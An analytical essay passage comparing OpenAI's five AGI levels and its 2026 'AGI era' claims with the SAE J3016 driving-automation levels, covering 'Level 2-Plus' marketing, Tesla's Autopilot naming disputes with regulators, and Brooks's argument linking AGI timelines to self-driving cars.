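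Operator clearly met the short definition of an agent, but not Bloomberg's more demanding one. It takes many steps and asks for help, as Altman had described to Tan two months earlier, but a dinner reservation is not really one of the "longer term tasks" he had in mind. Others used a stricter standard. In July 2024 The Decoder had cited Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, as expecting agents to act reliably only with GPT-6, and had matched such agents to Level 3. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about twenty months after Operator. The commentator Kuo similarly argues that Level 3's capabilities have arrived but its reliability has not, and that an agent that succeeds 80% of the time may fail where failure would hurt its user most.

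OpenAI had several definitions of an agent to choose from, and it brought up Level 3 while launching a product that met only the easiest of them. In the later history of the levels, this is the best evidence for the marketing charge.

OpenAI does not appear to have made a similar announcement for Level 4, although its geometry result of May 2026 gave it an obvious opportunity. If the levels had been mainly a publicity device, the company would probably have used them for one of its most impressive achievements. It seems to have moved on to other ways of describing progress. Kuo reports that Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, set goals of AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and AI that completes research projects independently by 2028. Dated goals expose the company to more embarrassment than undated levels, because the public can see when it misses them. Greg Brockman,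 OpenAI's president, preferred a percentage, saying of AGI, "I'd say I'm basically 70 to 80% there" (quoted in Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI*). A percentage is vaguer than the five levels, because it is unclear what a system 70 to 80% of the way to AGI can do.

### The "AGI era"

Five months later, at the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether the model qualified, and finished with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he answered that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account by The New Stack quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

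Siegler, a technology columnist, thinks that AGI has become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one. He finds this flippant, and blames OpenAI for much of the importance the term had gained. Gizmodo also took the remarks as hype. Such hype is common when AI companies release models, but Gizmodo thought OpenAI was unusually excited about this one.

Brockman's claim that AGI has arrived is not absurd. He presented it as his own opinion and admitted that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing". Astra was a large advance. In OpenAI's demonstrations, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while handling other tasks, and it helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers.

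But OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and nobody can test a spiritual concept against that definition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the launch omitted one of OpenAI's own benchmarks for economic work. Results on that benchmark would have been more directly relevant to the charter's definition than a contract or a game.

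The timing is also a reason for suspicion. In early April 2026, when Brockman gave his percentage, a declaration of AGI would still have gone to the expert panel. By September a declaration had no contractual effect, and he could make the claim freely. But OpenAI's models had improved a lot in those five months, so the dates are also consistent with him having changed his mind.

Axios's report of the briefing doesn't mention any of the five levels. Altman had hoped the levels would replace the question of whether a system is AGI, but in September 2026 OpenAI's president was answering that question again at a product launch. By then the charge of marketing applied more to the term "AGI" than to the levels.

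OpenAI attaches consequences to another graded scale, its preparedness framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Astra was the first model that OpenAI judged to have reached the "critical" threshold in cybersecurity, meaning that it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to do more safety testing and limited the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. Reaching the threshold also lost the company customers, whereas reaching Level 2 or Level 3 of the five AGI levels had no stated consequence.

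Altman and Brockman have called on AI labs to agree on limits to how intelligent a superintelligence can become and to put safeguards in place before each further step, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). To check one another's systems, the labs would need more precise definitions than the five levels OpenAI made public in 2024.

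## How the driving levels fared in advertising and public debate

The driving levels got their good reputation mostly from engineers and regulators. People heard about OpenAI's levels mainly through news stories and product launches, so a fairer comparison would look at how well the driving levels worked for journalists, advertisers and car buyers.

One of the guiding principles at the front of J3016 is that it should be useful in "engineering, law, media, and public discourse". Yet Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind it, told SAE International's magazine editors in a 2021 interview that J3016 is an engineering standard and "not really aimed at the general public". She said "you sort of have to be a geek" to see how the definitions fit together. SAE also publishes a simplified chart for laypeople, and Wendling thought it did a pretty good job. But her committee never found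 a correct way to draw the task of watching the road and responding, which separates Level 2 from Level 3.

### The words SAE rejects

Bloomberg's comparison referred to "self-driving" cars and Axios's to "fully autonomous vehicles". SAE International advises against both terms.

People use "self-driving" to mean that a car has nobody at the wheel, that its occupants leave all the driving to the system, or that the system does any part of the driving, as adaptive cruise control does.

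Researchers in robotics and AI used "autonomous" for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently. Later the word became a casual synonym for "automated", which hides whether a car depends on data or help from outside. SAE's engineers add that "autonomy" means self-government in law, but even the most advanced driving system obeys its users' commands.

Their advice has had little effect. They acknowledge that some American states had already used "autonomous" in law to mean roughly "Level 3 or above".

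### "Level 2-Plus"

Carmakers and their suppliers use "Level 2-Plus", or "L2+", for driver assistance that does more than a basic Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed while the driver's hands stay on the wheel. The more advanced systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel, and some can start a lane change themselves. Sellers want a name for the difference because drivers notice it. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces examples of the term from the marketing of two suppliers, ZF and Mobileye.

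None of this changes the level, because a hands-free driver must still watch the road, which a Level 3 driver does not have to do. For "Level 2-Plus" to be a level in between, the driver would have to be responsible for watching the road some of the time without knowing when. J3016 rules this out by prohibiting fractional levels.

Wendling told her interviewers, "There are no in-betweens!" When they later asked about Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system, which they said was widely considered the most sophisticated on sale, she said it was Level 2. The system does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong, so a camera watches the driver's face and the system switches itself off if the driver stops paying attention.

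Wendling expected marketing people to "play games with names", but she thought that a company passing off a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would face serious liability and complaints from competitors. The term "Level 2-Plus" largely avoids both risks, because a company that uses it claims only Level 2 while hinting at more, and competitors who also use it have little reason to object.

Sellers have some reason to use the label "Level 2+", because two Level 2 systems can differ a great deal in what they do and the number does not show it. But the plus sign suggests that the car is close to Level 3, where the driver's duties change, and a buyer who believes this may stop watching the road.

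### What the public understands

The market research firm J.D. Power, an MIT research consortium and the consumer education group PAVE tested drivers' understanding by asking which of seven definitions best matched the term "fully automated, self-driving vehicle". They counted the definitions that corresponded to Levels 4 and 5 as correct. People who thought they knew more about the technology scored worse. The team recommended more education.

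Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has worked on automated vehicle safety for over 25 years, called the results essentially meaningless in a Streetsblog op-ed, *We're Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*. He pointed out that SAE does not define "self-driving" and that calling a Level 4 feature "fully automated" is incorrect under J3016, so one of the two answers counted as correct was wrong.

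The mistake about Level 4 made the test more lenient, so it cannot explain the low scores. Koopman's objection to "self-driving" is more serious. Someone who had read about Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", which needs constant supervision, could reasonably have concluded that "self-driving" covers systems that need a driver. That might even be why people who thought they knew more did worse.

Koopman concluded that J3016 is hopeless for educating the public. He argued that if specialists could not write the question correctly, the average consumer has little hope. He is not a neutral judge, because he has proposed his own driving modes as a replacement, but he admits that he failed to write an accessible summary of the SAE levels himself.

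Kim and colleagues cite a finding by Harms and colleagues (2021) that 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car before any car with a Level 3 system was on sale in Europe. Some of them may have meant ordinary driver assistance, since "self-driving" is used loosely. Harms and colleagues also found that drivers feel less responsible for driving safely when a system's name contains "auto" or "automatic" instead of "assist". This is evidence against certain product names, but it does not show that the numbered levels mislead anyone.

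For their study, Kim and colleagues held a three-hour workshop at a 2023 conference with seven experts from research institutes, public bodies and the car industry. The experts worked in groups that stood in for drivers, manufacturers and policymakers. No ordinary drivers took part, so the workshop shows what specialists think drivers need.

The researchers also looked at advertising and owner's manuals. Carmakers mention the levels in press releases and marketing campaigns, but the manuals for Level 2 systems from Tesla, Ford, BMW, Nissan and others used only the companies' own product names. The sample is small, and Kim and colleagues suggest that carmakers may leave the levels out because a manual is essentially a legal document. Even so, these companies left J3016 out of the document that instructs drivers, although its main use is to make clear what the driver must do.

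### Product names and the regulators

The best-known dispute, California's case against Tesla, was about names. From May 2021 Tesla's website advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", though the cars could not drive themselves in this way. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed accusations in November 2023, and in December 2025 it adopted a judge's conclusion that both names were misleading and broke state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge wrote that Tesla's naming followed a "long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek, 2026).

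The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV instead gave the company 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot". Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced in February that Tesla had avoided the suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing.

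Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling. According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla argues that the DMV presented no evidence that consumers were actually confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing warnings. The court does not appear to have decided the suit by late 2026. Tesla's complaint about evidence is partly justified, since there are few good studies, but the finding that names affect how responsible drivers feel weakens it.

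In a December 2023 recall filing, Tesla described Autopilot as SAE Level 2, according to NHTSA, the US road safety agency. Anyone who knew the standard could see from that filing that the name "Autopilot" suggested more automation than the system provided.

Tesla's customers have had less success than the DMV. On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California buyers sue as a group over Tesla's claim that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving. The judges found that the case raised too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). They did not rule on whether the advertising was false, and the case continues. The buyers have since asked the full court to hear the case, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To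 Save False Ad Class*.

Tesla dropped the "Self-Driving" name in Europe as it sought approval for the system. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that the company began using "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites in October 2026. Dutch regulators had approved a more restricted version in April, while stating that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving".

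China went furthest in restricting how carmakers advertise driver assistance. In April 2025 its industry ministry told nearly 60 carmaker representatives to stop using "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" in advertisements for these features, according to Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025). InsideEVs reports that companies must instead name the appropriate level of assisted driving. Officials also wanted carmakers to explain abbreviations such as NOA ("Navigate on Autopilot") fully in Chinese, according to Sixth Tone.

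China is now introducing binding rules for the systems themselves. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports a national standard that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers how the systems work, user instructions and training. About 70% of new passenger cars in China now have these systems. Gasgoo's *Official Stance* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the ministry asked for comments on a draft that would bar Level 2 cars from showing "small blue lights" on the outside.

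Chinese regulators treat a car's automation level as a remedy for vague advertising, while Koopman thinks the public cannot understand it. Both could be right, since "Level 2" is hard for buyers to interpret, but advertisers have much less room to stretch its meaning than that of "smart driving".

### What the standard did well

Wendling answered critics that they needed J3016's vocabulary even to argue about it. Regulators rely on that vocabulary. In a letter demanding information from Tesla, NHTSA took its definition of the dynamic driving task directly from J3016, so Tesla could not answer with a more convenient definition of its own. China's national levels broadly parallel SAE's, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). These examples partly support the claim by DeepMind's researchers that the driving levels made policy discussions clearer, at least among people who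 write and enforce rules.

SAE's tenth-anniversary report, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024), makes the related argument that the standard first gave engineers common terms and then grew with the field. Later editions covered people's roles in more detail, and then fleets and remote assistance centers. SAE was assessing its own standard, but the revisions did happen. The 2021 edition, for example, separated remote driving from remote assistance. If a driverless car gets stuck behind a double-parked one, a person at a distant desk might steer it around with a joystick, or might send it instructions and let it do the driving. Wendling said the first makes the feature Level 3 and the second makes it Level 4.

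Critics have also struggled to produce a better scale. Kim and colleagues conclude that proposing a clearly better taxonomy is "far from straightforward". Seppelt and colleagues, whose 2019 study they cite, looked for better names for the levels and found no ideal ones for Levels 2, 3 and 4, where a misunderstanding is most dangerous. A European project called MEDIATOR simplified the scale by merging Levels 3 and 4, but the person behind the wheel would not know from the merged category whether she could go to sleep.

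Kim and colleagues suggest detailed categories for experts and a few plainly named modes, such as "assisted driving", for everyone else. They would also reconsider the numbers, because people treat the levels as a ranking regardless of what SAE's engineers write.

### From late cars to late AGI

Self-driving cars came much later than their promoters had promised, so comparing AI with them also suggests that AGI may arrive late. The roboticist Brooks drew that conclusion in 2019 in *AGI Has Been Delayed*. He listed some of Elon Musk's predictions for Tesla: in 2015, "complete autonomy" by 2017; in 2017, cars that people could safely sleep in within about two years; and in 2019, a million cars that could drive unsupervised the following year.

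Brooks argued that AGI cannot arrive before self-driving cars, because an AI with human-level general intelligence should be able to drive a car, while a car can drive itself without general intelligence. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to spread "over the next 30 to 50 years". If so, AGI would come no earlier than about 2049.

The logic is sound, but both premises are doubtful. Urmson was describing how long the cars would take to spread. One of Brooks's readers quoted other interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years. Brooks replied, correctly, that these would not be Level 5. But a lower bound on when AGI will arrive depends on when a machine can first drive as well as a person, and the cars could take decades to spread after that.

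The other premise depends on what AGI means. A system could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, or DeepMind's standard for cognitive tasks, without being able to drive. Brooks could insist on a definition that includes driving, but then AI could transform office work and science long before it counted as AGI, and the forecast would be little help in predicting when those changes would come.

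Driverless services have since progressed further than a pessimist might have expected in 2019, though not as far as Musk promised. When Brooks wrote, every trial on public roads had a safety person on board, and Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, accepted only 400 approved riders in Phoenix. In October 2020 Waymo opened a service there to the public without safety drivers, and it later expanded to other American cities. Within its service areas it passes Brooks's tests for a real autonomous taxi: it takes paying members of the public where they choose to go, on ordinary streets, with no safety driver. But a service limited to certain areas is Level 4, and Brooks's bound was for Level 5.

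Progress in automated driving has been a poor guide to when machines would master intellectual work, where AI has advanced faster. One of Brooks's readers mentioned GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, as a sign of progress. Seven years later, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in geometry, while no car could yet drive everywhere a person can.

Brooks told a reader who admired Tesla's Autopilot on the highway that good average performance does not cover the rare cases, which were what delayed deployment. The same problem affects AI agents that usually succeed but still need supervision.

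### Checking a seller's claim

AI companies could stretch the level names on an AI scale in the same way. Car companies stretched the Level 2 label even though SAE's engineers deny that a higher level is better. On OpenAI's scale a higher level is supposed to be better, so companies would have even more reason to advertise a "Level 3-Plus" agent.

Anyone who doubts a carmaker's "Level 2-Plus" can download SAE's J3016 for free and see that it defines no such level. OpenAI, by contrast, never published its full scale or the more detailed paper. When Altman called Operator the beginning of Level 3, skeptics could check his claim only against a one-line definition and Bloomberg's paraphrase.

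Publishing the definitions does not settle every dispute. Koopman describes a "level two loophole", in which a company testing more advanced automation on public roads tries to avoid oversight by calling it Level 2 on the grounds that a human driver is supervising it. This is incorrect under J3016, but the level depends on what the company designed the feature to do, which outsiders may find hard to prove. An AI scale based on performance could avoid this difficulty if its tasks and pass marks were published.

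Regulators can act before such a scale exists. The California DMV acted against the name "Autopilot" under a state law on misleading advertising, and a similar law could apply to an AI company that sells an unreliable agent under a name that overstates its abilities.
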